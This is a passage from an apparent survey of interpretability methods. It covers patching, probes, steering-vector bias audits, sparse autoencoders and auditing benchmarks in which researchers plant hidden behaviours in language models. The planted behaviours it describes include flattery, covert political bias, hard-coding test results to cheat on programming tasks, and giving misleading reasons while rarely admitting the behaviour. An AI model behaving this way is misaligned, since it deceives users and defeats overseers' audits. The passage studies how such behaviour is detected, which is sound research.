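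Access to activations brings its own search problem, over components instead of inputs, because patching needs a separate run for each component. For a model with 10,000 components, one pair of prompts takes 10,000 patched runs and two ordinary ones. Averaging over 100 pairs takes about a million runs, and testing every pair of components on a single pair of prompts would take about 50 million. Finer components require even more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when the language model Chinchilla 70B reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each of them once would take about 10 months at 100 runs a second.

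### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from a gradient. If a component's activation is a in the run under study and a′ in the comparison run, then

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × (rate at which D changes with a).

Here the effect is the change in D, before any rescaling. When a component has many activations, the method adds up these products. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every rate through reverse-mode differentiation. Even if the backward pass takes as much computing as 10 forward passes, the total for 10,000 components is equivalent to 12 forward passes instead of 10,002. For 100 pairs of prompts, it is 1,200 instead of about a million.

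The formula assumes that the output changes at the same rate all the way from a to a′. Kramár and colleagues found two common ways this assumption makes the method miss important components. One is saturation. An attention head weights each word using a function that, like the sigmoid, flattens out as its output nears 0 or 1. If a patch moves the sigmoid's input from 6 to 0, its output falls by 0.50, but the slope at 6 predicts a fall of only 0.015.

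The other problem is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the reduction by 10 per cent, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues reduce the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and cancellation by repeating the backward pass with one layer's contribution removed each time. They also recommend patching the components with the largest estimates to check those estimates. Checking the top 100 of 10,000 components takes 100 more runs, but it misses any important component that the estimate ranked low.

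*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from the language model GPT-2, in which attribution patching ranked an attention head 27th when its true effect was the seventh largest. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from the layers after the patched component.

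Zhang and Wang's remedy uses second derivatives in the direction of the patch. For Llama-3.1-8B, applying it in five small steps cut the error from 20 to 3.5 per cent on indirect object identification. In this standard task, the model should complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". On a test of factual recall, the error fell only from 53 to 49 per cent.

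Another remedy combines estimates with exact measurements. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer they tested in Gemma-2-9B. They used some of these measurements to find the median error and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. This left 17 to 26 per cent less error than using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

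Results on one kind of model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no statistically significant correlation (0.089) between attribution patching and activation patching for the robot-control model π0.5.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output score back through the network. It treats some of the network's calculations as constants during the backward pass. For example, when a layer rescales its activations by their spread, RelP holds the spread fixed.

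GELU, an activation function used in many language models, shows why this can help. It multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −0.75, its slope is almost exactly zero. If a patch raises x to 2, the output rises by 2.12, but attribution patching predicts almost no change. RelP holds Φ(x) constant at 0.227, its value at x = −0.75, and predicts a rise of 2.75 × 0.227 = 0.62. This is still far too low, but the component no longer looks irrelevant.

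RelP also takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both approximations with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs for indirect object identification. The table gives the correlations for four of the eight models they tested, with attribution patching before the slash and RelP after it. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its result, and feed-forward layers process each word separately.

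| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP did better in all but one of these comparisons, though its correlations for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, were only 0.55 to 0.62. Correlation also measures agreement in the pattern of effects, not their size. Unlike attribution patching, RelP requires the user to choose backward rules that suit the model's design.

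### Comparison inputs and unstable circuits

Patching measures a component's effect relative to a comparison input, so the result depends on that input, much as an attribution depends on its replacement value. Zhang and Nanda made the comparison input in two ways. They either swapped the key words for similar ones, as with the two landmarks, or added random noise to the numbers that represent those words. When they patched groups of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL on factual recall, the measured effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise. That peak was two to five times as high as the one with swapped words, which hardly stood out.

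On indirect object identification, the two methods also picked out different attention heads. With noise, one head that normally helps GPT-2 find the answer appeared to hinder it. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual processing, and they recommend swapping words instead.

Researchers often combine patching results into a circuit, a small set of components and connections meant to account for a behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much circuits change when the data or settings change. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When they drew new samples from the same set of prompts, the average overlap was 0.561. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.799.

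Changing the settings could produce almost entirely different circuits. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. One choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet each reproduced the model's answer on about 80 per cent of the inputs, so someone who found only one circuit would have had no sign that the other existed.

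Some of the variation comes from approximating the effects with attribution patching. When Méloux and colleagues patched GPT-2's connections exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its average. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the average. The variation under exact patching suggests that a connection matters more for some inputs than for others, which a single circuit for the whole task doesn't show.

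Newer methods can make circuits more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an overlap above 0.95 between circuits from repeated runs on image classifiers. For language models, a method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) was at least as stable as a standard method when the data changed. A stable circuit still depends on the comparison inputs, and another circuit may explain the behaviour equally well.

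### Probes, and information the model does not use

A probe is a simple model that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To build one for past defaults, an explainer runs the network on applications whose default status is known, stores one layer's activations and fits a weighted sum that separates applications with past defaults from those without. If the layer has 4,096 activations, this linear probe has 4,097 numbers to fit, one weight per activation plus a constant. Collecting 10,000 examples takes 10,000 runs, after which the probe can predict the property for a new application from a single run.

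A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the first layer of the lender's network copies all 10 fields. A probe could then read each of the seven irrelevant fields perfectly, although none of them affects the decision. To test whether the network uses a field, the explainer has to overwrite the copy and see whether the output changes.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe the same point mathematically. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by weights W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then

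W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

A probe can detect the change v, but v does not affect the next layer's result. Such changes make up the null space of W.

A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot read. The fraud filter flags a payment when exactly one of two countries is "abroad". If two activations each record one country, a linear probe cannot read from them whether exactly one is abroad. A more flexible probe could, but it might be computing the result itself when the network never does.

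### Steering vectors and an audit for bias

A steering vector is a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept. The simplest way to find one is to take the average activations on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it. An explainer then adds the vector to the layer's activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. This tests whether the model uses the concept, as well as whether the concept is present in the activations.

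Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used this approach to look for bias. Their version gives more weight to texts that the model itself associates strongly with one side of the concept. For an input with activations h, they first remove whatever the input already contains along the direction, and then add a chosen amount λ of the steering vector v:

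h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv.

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how far h lies along v̂ compared with neutral texts. For gender, λ runs from −1 at the masculine end to 1 at the feminine end in steps of 0.2, which takes 11 runs per input. The sensitivity score is the slope of the line that best fits the outputs.

They tested language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four simulated tasks. The models decided court cases with a transcript of the defendant's speech as the only evidence, rated 1,000 loan applicants, chose applicants for university and answered medical exam questions. For comparison, a black-box test changed the stated gender or ethnicity, the applicant's first name or the defendant's dialect.

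Both methods found little bias in most models on the admissions and medical tasks, but they often disagreed on credit scoring. The table gives the bias in predictions of bad credit, in percentage points. A negative score means the model predicted bad credit less often for women.

| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | First steering vector | Second steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
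| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

For Llama-3.1, changing the stated gender made almost no difference, while steering had a clear effect. But the two scores are on different scales. The black-box score is the difference between women and men, while the steering score is the change per unit of λ, whose full range covers two units. A larger steering score therefore does not by itself prove that the black-box test missed something.

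The names column gives better evidence. Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names that US parents give almost exclusively to one sex, and Llama-3.1's predictions then differed by 4.26 points between girls' and boys' names. So the bias was real, and the original test had missed it by changing the wrong part of the input. But the names test also used only queries. When it included slightly less one-sided names, the difference fell to 1.26 points, so an auditor without the steering result could easily have settled on a test that showed little bias. For Qwen2.5, changing the stated gender revealed about as much bias as steering did.

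The results for race in the court cases are harder to interpret. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, had a steering score of 19.66 for convictions with a vector derived from African American and mainstream white dialects. The score fell to 4.62 with a vector derived from texts in which people wrote as themselves and as someone of another race. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the scores differ because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

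The black-box scores for Saul-7B differed even more. The model convicted speakers of the African American dialect 2.91 points more often, but when the prompt stated the defendant's race, it convicted black defendants 14.70 points less often. Cyberey and colleagues treat such conflicts as a sign that black-box tests are unreliable. Both results could also be correct, because a model may respond differently to a racial label than to a dialect.

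In the other three models, steering towards the black racial concept raised conviction rates by 2.25 to 6.61 points per unit of λ, but defendants who spoke the African American dialect were convicted slightly less often than those who spoke the mainstream one. Changing the internal direction affected the verdicts, but the test sentences did not produce the corresponding bias. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that a biased representation does not always lead to an unfair outcome. A court or regulator concerned with outcomes would therefore also need tests on realistic inputs.

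The audit also used first-order Sobol indices to check whether steering changed the influence of other inputs, such as credit history. For the five most influential inputs in each model, steering changed the indices by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for changing the stated gender and 0.07 for adding names. On this measure, steering isolated gender better than either change to the text.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

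With a probe or a steering vector, the explainer has to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being given any concepts. It learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each set of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

The list z records how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and the function σ keeps most of these values at zero. Training adjusts the weights to make ĥ close to h. Papers usually call the entries "features", but the entries describe the network's internal state rather than parts of its input.

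The dictionaries can be very large. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses one with about 131,000 entries for a single feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B. Each entry has 4,096 weights for detecting it and another 4,096 for writing it back, so the dictionary has about 1.1 billion weights. Dictionaries of this size for all 32 layers would have about 34 billion weights, over four times as many as the model.

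Collecting the training data for a dictionary also takes many runs of the model. If the dictionary needs a billion tokens of text, an assumed but realistic figure, the model has to process the equivalent of a million 1,000-token prompts before the first explanation. The explainer can reuse the dictionary for later explanations of the same model, so the average number of these runs per explanation falls with each reuse.

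Another model usually labels each dictionary entry after reading texts on which the entry is active. A convincing label is weak evidence that the entry matters. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which automatic labelling produced plausible descriptions even for dictionaries trained on networks with random weights.

A dictionary's entries depend partly on chance. When Paulo and Belrose trained large dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights, the dictionaries shared just 30 per cent of their entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that, on average, an entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. The studies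 used different models and dictionary sizes, so the difference between 30 and 75 per cent cannot be attributed to a single cause.

Most of the unstable entries seem to matter little to the output. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of the stable entries harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable entries also tended to respond to punctuation and word fragments. But an explanation that relies on an unstable entry may be impossible to reproduce with a new dictionary.

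Dictionaries can make circuits much smaller. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied how the small language model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 dictionary entries accounted for most of the model's performance on this task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison keeps the part of the activations that the dictionaries fail to reproduce. When the researchers removed that part from the residual stream, performance collapsed, so the model was using information that the dictionary entries did not contain.

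Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, replaces parts of the model with sparse substitutes trained to imitate its feed-forward layers. Researchers then trace how the substitutes' active entries affect one another and the output for a particular prompt, and draw these intermediate steps as a graph. The method needs trained substitutes throughout the model, so setting it up takes roughly as much work as training a full set of dictionaries. The explanation is also partly about the substitutes, which can reproduce a layer's results by a different calculation. Adding back their errors makes the output match the original model's, but the graph does not explain those errors.

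### Unnatural internal states

Overwriting an activation can put the network in a state that no input would produce. In the first lender network, copying u = 1 into the run for a low-income applicant creates such a state, because u should be 1 only when income is high. This is harmless if later layers read only g and u. But if a later unit compares u with income, its response to that combination doesn't show how the network handles real applications.

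Grant and colleagues give a small example in which an unnatural state produces the expected output for the wrong reason. A network has three intermediate units and chooses class A if any of them is active. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and those of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input makes the network choose A, but it does so by activating the third unit, which no natural input of either class activates. A researcher could wrongly conclude from the output that they had found the direction that normally separates the classes.

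Experiments by Grant and colleagues suggest that unnatural states are common. They tested average differences, reconstructions from sparse autoencoders and a method that learns which direction to overwrite, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. They stress that this does not make the resulting explanations wrong. For example, a change in the next layer's null space does not affect that layer's result. But an intervention that looks harmless on one set of inputs can change the output on another, and testing every context is infeasible.

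Methods that learn a direction add a risk, because training rewards any direction that produces the intended output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that such methods can inflate an effect by using routes through the network that copying the whole state does not. With the attention weights held fixed, copying the whole state kept 90 per cent of its effect, but the extra effect of the learned intervention ran largely through those weights.

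Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training the intervention to stay close to natural activations. In a simulated task, a measure of the distance between altered and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the intervention still produced the intended class more than 99 per cent of the time. They caution that a smaller distance makes the intervention less likely to activate an unused route but does not rule this out.

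Ordinary inputs provide another check on whether a steering result comes from an unnatural state. In the credit-scoring audit, the names test produced a bias in the same direction as steering for all four models, without editing activations. The bias is therefore unlikely to have come only from an unnatural state, although the test does not confirm the size of the steering scores. In the court cases, changing the dialect did not reproduce the steering result for three of the four models, so an unnatural state remains a possible explanation there.

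## Comparisons on language models with planted behaviours

Nobody knew beforehand how biased the models in the credit-scoring audit were, so when queries and steering gave different results, Cyberey and colleagues could not check which was closer to the truth. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model through extra training. They then know what a correct explanation must contain and can score every explainer against it. AI safety researchers call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

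Planting a behaviour sacrifices some realism. An ordinary model picks up its habits from a vast mixture of data, while a planted behaviour usually comes from brief training on one narrow subject. Such training can leave unusual traces in the activations, which make the behaviour easier for a white-box tool to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training matters. They used seven methods to give each of 61 small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their white-box tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

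The oracle led to the right quirk in 41.1 per cent of trials on average. When new models learned the quirks only from the first models' answers, the rate fell to 16.3 per cent. It was 10.8 per cent for models that learned the quirk during a standard stage of their original training, a setup that Szablewski and colleagues consider more realistic. A white-box tool can therefore succeed at very different rates on models that behave alike.

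Planting a behaviour also guarantees that it has a short, correct explanation, because a researcher described the behaviour before training began. A behaviour that arises from ordinary training may have no such explanation.

### Hidden decision rules and ten queries

Zhong and colleagues planted decision trees in 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Each copy reads a description with 10 named fields, five numeric and five with two possible values, and answers yes or no to whether to buy a car, watch a film or treat a request as a policy violation, depending on the copy. Each tree has one to four levels and uses as many fields as it has levels. With a two-level tree, a copy might answer yes to a new car under $40,000 or a used car under $15,000.

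The copies also differ in how they explain their answers. One group learned to give reasons taken from the true rule after its answers. Another learned only the answers, so its reasons are mostly empty or made up. The rest learned to give confident reasons based on a false rule that shares no field with the true one.

The explainer, GPT-5.1, sees 10 random inputs with the model's answers and writes a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applies to 90 new inputs. One version of the explainer gets only these examples, while others also get either the model's stated reasons or the output of one white-box tool on the same 10 inputs. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that the rule predicted. The logit lens turns a layer's activations into words by sending them straight to the model's final step.

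| Added to the 10 queries | No trained reasons | Faithful reasons | Misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a tree-fitting program replaces GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

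The 90 per cent confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so differences of a point or so mean little. Without trained reasons, RelP beat queries alone by 4.7 points. With faithful reasons, asking the model worked best, though its interval overlaps RelP's. No version in the table received both the reasons and RelP's output, so the comparison doesn't show whether RelP would add anything to faithful reasons.

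The program in the last row uses only the 10 queries. It generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the answers and combines their votes on each new input. It outperformed GPT-5.1, which had the same queries, in all three groups, and came within 0.2 points of RelP when the reasons were misleading. GPT-5.1's instructions did not mention trees. As with monotone and additive models, knowing the form of the rule partly made up for the lack of access to internals.

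### What the white-box tools picked up

RelP's advantage over queries alone was much larger in naming the right fields than in accuracy. Zhong and colleagues score the naming of fields with F1, which combines the share of named fields that belong to the rule with the share of the rule's fields that the explainer named. Without trained reasons, RelP scored 78.4 per cent and queries alone scored 61.6. For four-level trees, the gap was 22.7 points in F1 but only 3.6 in accuracy.

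To predict the answers, the explainer needs to know the thresholds and the verdict at the end of each path, as well as the fields. A four-level tree has 16 end points. If they are equally likely, 10 random queries miss any given one with probability (15/16)¹⁰, or 52 per cent. Even an explainer who knew every test in the tree, but had to learn the verdicts from the queries, would have to guess on about half of the new inputs and average about 74 per cent accuracy.

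To find out why most white-box tools added so little, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that several of them gave to the two-valued fields in 80 car-buying models. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in scores with RelP, 19 per cent with gradients and 2 per cent with the logit lens. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule. A model has to represent all 10 fields to read the description, so a tool that reads activations will find them all. A gradient measures whether changing a field would affect the answer, which is much closer to what the explainer needs.

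That account fits circuit tracing less well, since circuit tracing does follow effects through to the output, and Zhong and colleagues left it out of this analysis. Circuit tracing also produced so much output that they had to filter it and cut it to about 200,000 tokens. Both circuit tracing and the sparse autoencoders relied on dictionaries made before the rules were planted, which may have had no entries matching those rules.

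Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent try to improve the explainer. The agent tested 78 variants in about 25 hours and beat RelP by only one or two points, without finding any new source of information. This makes it less likely that the other tools failed only because of how GPT-5.1 received their output.

RelP helped most when queries were scarce. With three queries instead of 10, its lead over queries alone grew to about 10 points, except in the group with faithful reasons. To see why, suppose the model's answer depends on one of 10 two-valued fields. After three random queries, a wrong field still fits all the answers with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four, so on average more than two of the nine wrong fields remain possible. After 10, the average is about 0.02. RelP scores every field on every query, so a single query may be enough to point to the right one. Additional queries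 supply the same information more slowly, and the lead shrank as Zhong and colleagues raised the number of queries to 50.

The queries in Pando were random, which also limits an explainer without access to internals. An explainer that can choose its inputs can look for the branches of the tree that the first queries missed. Zhong and colleagues name choosing inputs this way as the natural next step.

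### Better questions or internal evidence

An auditor with a white-box tool may find a hidden behaviour that another auditor missed in ordinary conversation. The tool may have revealed something that only the internals contain, or it may have led the auditor to ask a question that anyone could have asked. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they varied the models' reasons to control for it.

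They also prove a limit on what internals can add. Let D be the queries, V the model's stated reasons, W the output of a white-box tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, in addition to X. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The quantity I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. The gain can't be negative, because a predictor can ignore W. The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy is one half plus the average distance between its probability of "yes" and one half. Learning W can increase that distance by no more than it shifts the probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average shift to the square root on the right, which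 gives the upper limit on the gain.

If a model's stated reasons give its whole rule, its answer to every new input is already known. The new information, I, is then zero, and no white-box tool can improve the predictions. But even a little new information can allow a noticeable gain. A five-point gain requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, which is less than 1 per cent of the uncertainty in a coin toss (0.69 on the same scale).

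The proposition also concerns an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. A real explainer can benefit from a tool that adds no information. For example, the formula g ∨ (a ∧ b) is far easier to use than a table of the lender's answers to all 1,024 applications, although the table already contains all the information about the lender's outputs.

### How far to trust a model's own reasons

Pando's models were trained to give reasons that were either right or entirely wrong. For ordinary language models, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* expresses the gain in predictive accuracy from a model's explanations as a share of the errors that were there to remove:

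(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise in accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, for example, removes a fifth of the errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors. By the same measure, the faithful reasons in Pando removed 33 per cent, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

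Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predicting models into giving the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that one should not actively intervene. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle.

A model's own explanation helped more in predicting its behaviour than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and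 each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model could predict itself.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations from one run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence about either. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers worse.

An auditor can test a model's reasons with further queries rather than accept or reject them outright. In Pando, faithful reasons raised accuracy by 8.8 points over queries alone, while misleading ones lowered it by only 1.9. The 10 known answers probably ruled out many of the false rules.

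### Searching for a behaviour that nobody has named

In Pando, the search is limited from the start to rules about 10 fields, but an auditor of a general-purpose model may not know what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied that problem in *AuditBench* by planting 14 behaviours in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy. Each appears in four models trained in different ways, for a total of 56 models. The models rarely admit to the behaviour when asked.

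The investigator is an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can hold ordinary conversations with the model it is investigating, and in most versions it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it makes 10 guesses, and it succeeds if another model judges that at least one of them describes the planted behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

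With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tools used an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts, sent them to the model under investigation and returned the answers together. With three tools of this kind, the agent succeeded in 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent of attempts. When it had to write the prompts for the same three methods itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

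White-box tools helped on only some of the models. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it and half from conversations that demonstrated it. Among the less secretive models, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent on those trained on documents, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone, but made almost no difference on those trained on conversations. On the more secretive models, they did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone. The hardest group was the secretive models trained on conversations, where no tool, white-box or black-box, beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

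One behaviour shows how easily an auditor could mistake the benefit of better questions for the benefit of internal evidence. A model trained on documents argued against regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific AI laws. Using chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw dictionary entries about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy and succeeded eight times. Two of the tools that wrote varied prompts succeeded 15 times using only the model's outputs, so comparing the autoencoder only with ordinary chat would overstate the value of access to internals.

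The comparison was uneven, however. One call to a prompt-writing tool could send the model 100 prompts, while a chat message sent one. Tool outputs did not count towards the 25,000-token limit. The three white-box tools that only read activations, including the sparse autoencoder, ran on 50 fixed, general prompts, and the agent could not use them to investigate a subject it suspected. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of one subject might leave no trace in the activations from those prompts. The results show which tools helped this agent, but not how much information each kind of access provides.

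### Why an agent can miss what a tool has found

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, without involving the agent. Some tools did well on that test but still failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it partly to the agent not using the tools. In two thirds of the attempts that offered one of the black-box tools, the agent never used it.

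Other tools distracted the agent from better ideas. One gave it summaries of conversations from an automated search for dangerous behaviour. Agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these attempts, the agent used its questions to test suspicions taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The overall success rate with this tool was 30.9 per cent, lower than with chat alone. A steering vector meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

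An agent can be given accurate evidence and still not work out the planted behaviour. One such behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out a closely related entry, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The connection is easy to see for someone who already knows the behaviour, but an agent has to think of the behaviour before it can recognise that the entry fits.

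The agent's ability therefore affects the measured value of every tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may depend less on how researchers package a tool.

### A blinded audit of clinical models

A much stronger auditor did well with queries alone on a narrower task. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to examine models that predict how stroke patients will fare. The models range from logistic regression to small neural networks, and none is a language model. Liu and Yang trained them on records from the International Stroke Trial, a large study of stroke treatments.

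Eight of the 32 models were clean, and each of the other 24 had one planted flaw:

- **An underestimated group.** The model's predicted risk was too low for patients who met two or three conditions.
- **A reversed risk factor.** A factor that should raise the predicted risk lowered it, or the other way round.
- **An implausible step.** The risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

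For the underestimated groups, Liu and Yang lowered the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, by 1. This lowers a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 27 per cent.

The auditor did not know which models had flaws, or that anyone had planted them. It could invent patients and get a model's predictions for them by writing code that a tool ran. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. The three failures all involved the weakest of the reversed factors. In 68 of the 69 successes, the auditor listed the planted flaw first among the problems it reported.

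GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate formula for each model. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6 per cent of the variation in the model's log-odds, compared with 95.9 per cent for simpler formulas fitted by an analyst. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so a doctor would struggle to understand one quickly.

False alarms were the main weakness. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these described real features of the model that were too small to pass. About 15 per cent of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all. The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report with further queries before anyone acts on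 it.

A script without a language model found all 24 flaws. It was written by people who already knew the three kinds of flaw, and it included a list of established risk factors. The language model had no such list, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw. The audit therefore doesn't show how well either would detect a flaw that nobody had thought of.

### Why the results differ

Pando and AuditBench involve different tasks. In Pando, the task is largely to find which fields in a given input affect the answer, and a gradient measures something very close to that. In AuditBench, the agent must first find the subject on which the model behaves oddly. A gradient computed on an ordinary prompt scores only the words in that prompt, so it can't reveal a subject the prompt leaves out. The agent may well find that subject by trying a hundred varied prompts.

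Planting a behaviour can also change what there is to find. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short code snippet in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave another language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the behaviour would change. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, did not improve its predictions.

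Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, and so stands out. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt already. The tools' outputs tended to include both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. This agrees with Pando's results for tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, so their results are not evidence about RelP. They also excluded patching and steering, because they considered changing the model too close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to forecast.

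Models also differ in how much their own words reveal. In Pando, a model's stated reason, when faithful, can contain the whole rule. Answers from AuditBench's models seldom acknowledge a planted behaviour, but some models show it in almost every answer. The clinical models give no reasons, and the auditor's success with them came entirely from experiments.

Those experiments had no tight limit on queries, unlike Pando's 10. In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), the same researchers, Liu and Yang, compared the two kinds of access, also without a tight query limit. They planted relationships in networks with up to 38,401 weights, trained on simulated patients. GPT-6 Astra could run calculations either on the weights or only on the network's predictions. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, 12 of them without the weights, and its formulas were almost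 equally accurate either way. Liu and Yang contrast this with an audit by Nusrat and Nusrat in which queries did worse than reading the weights. The auditor in that study had no calculator and could make only a limited number of requests.

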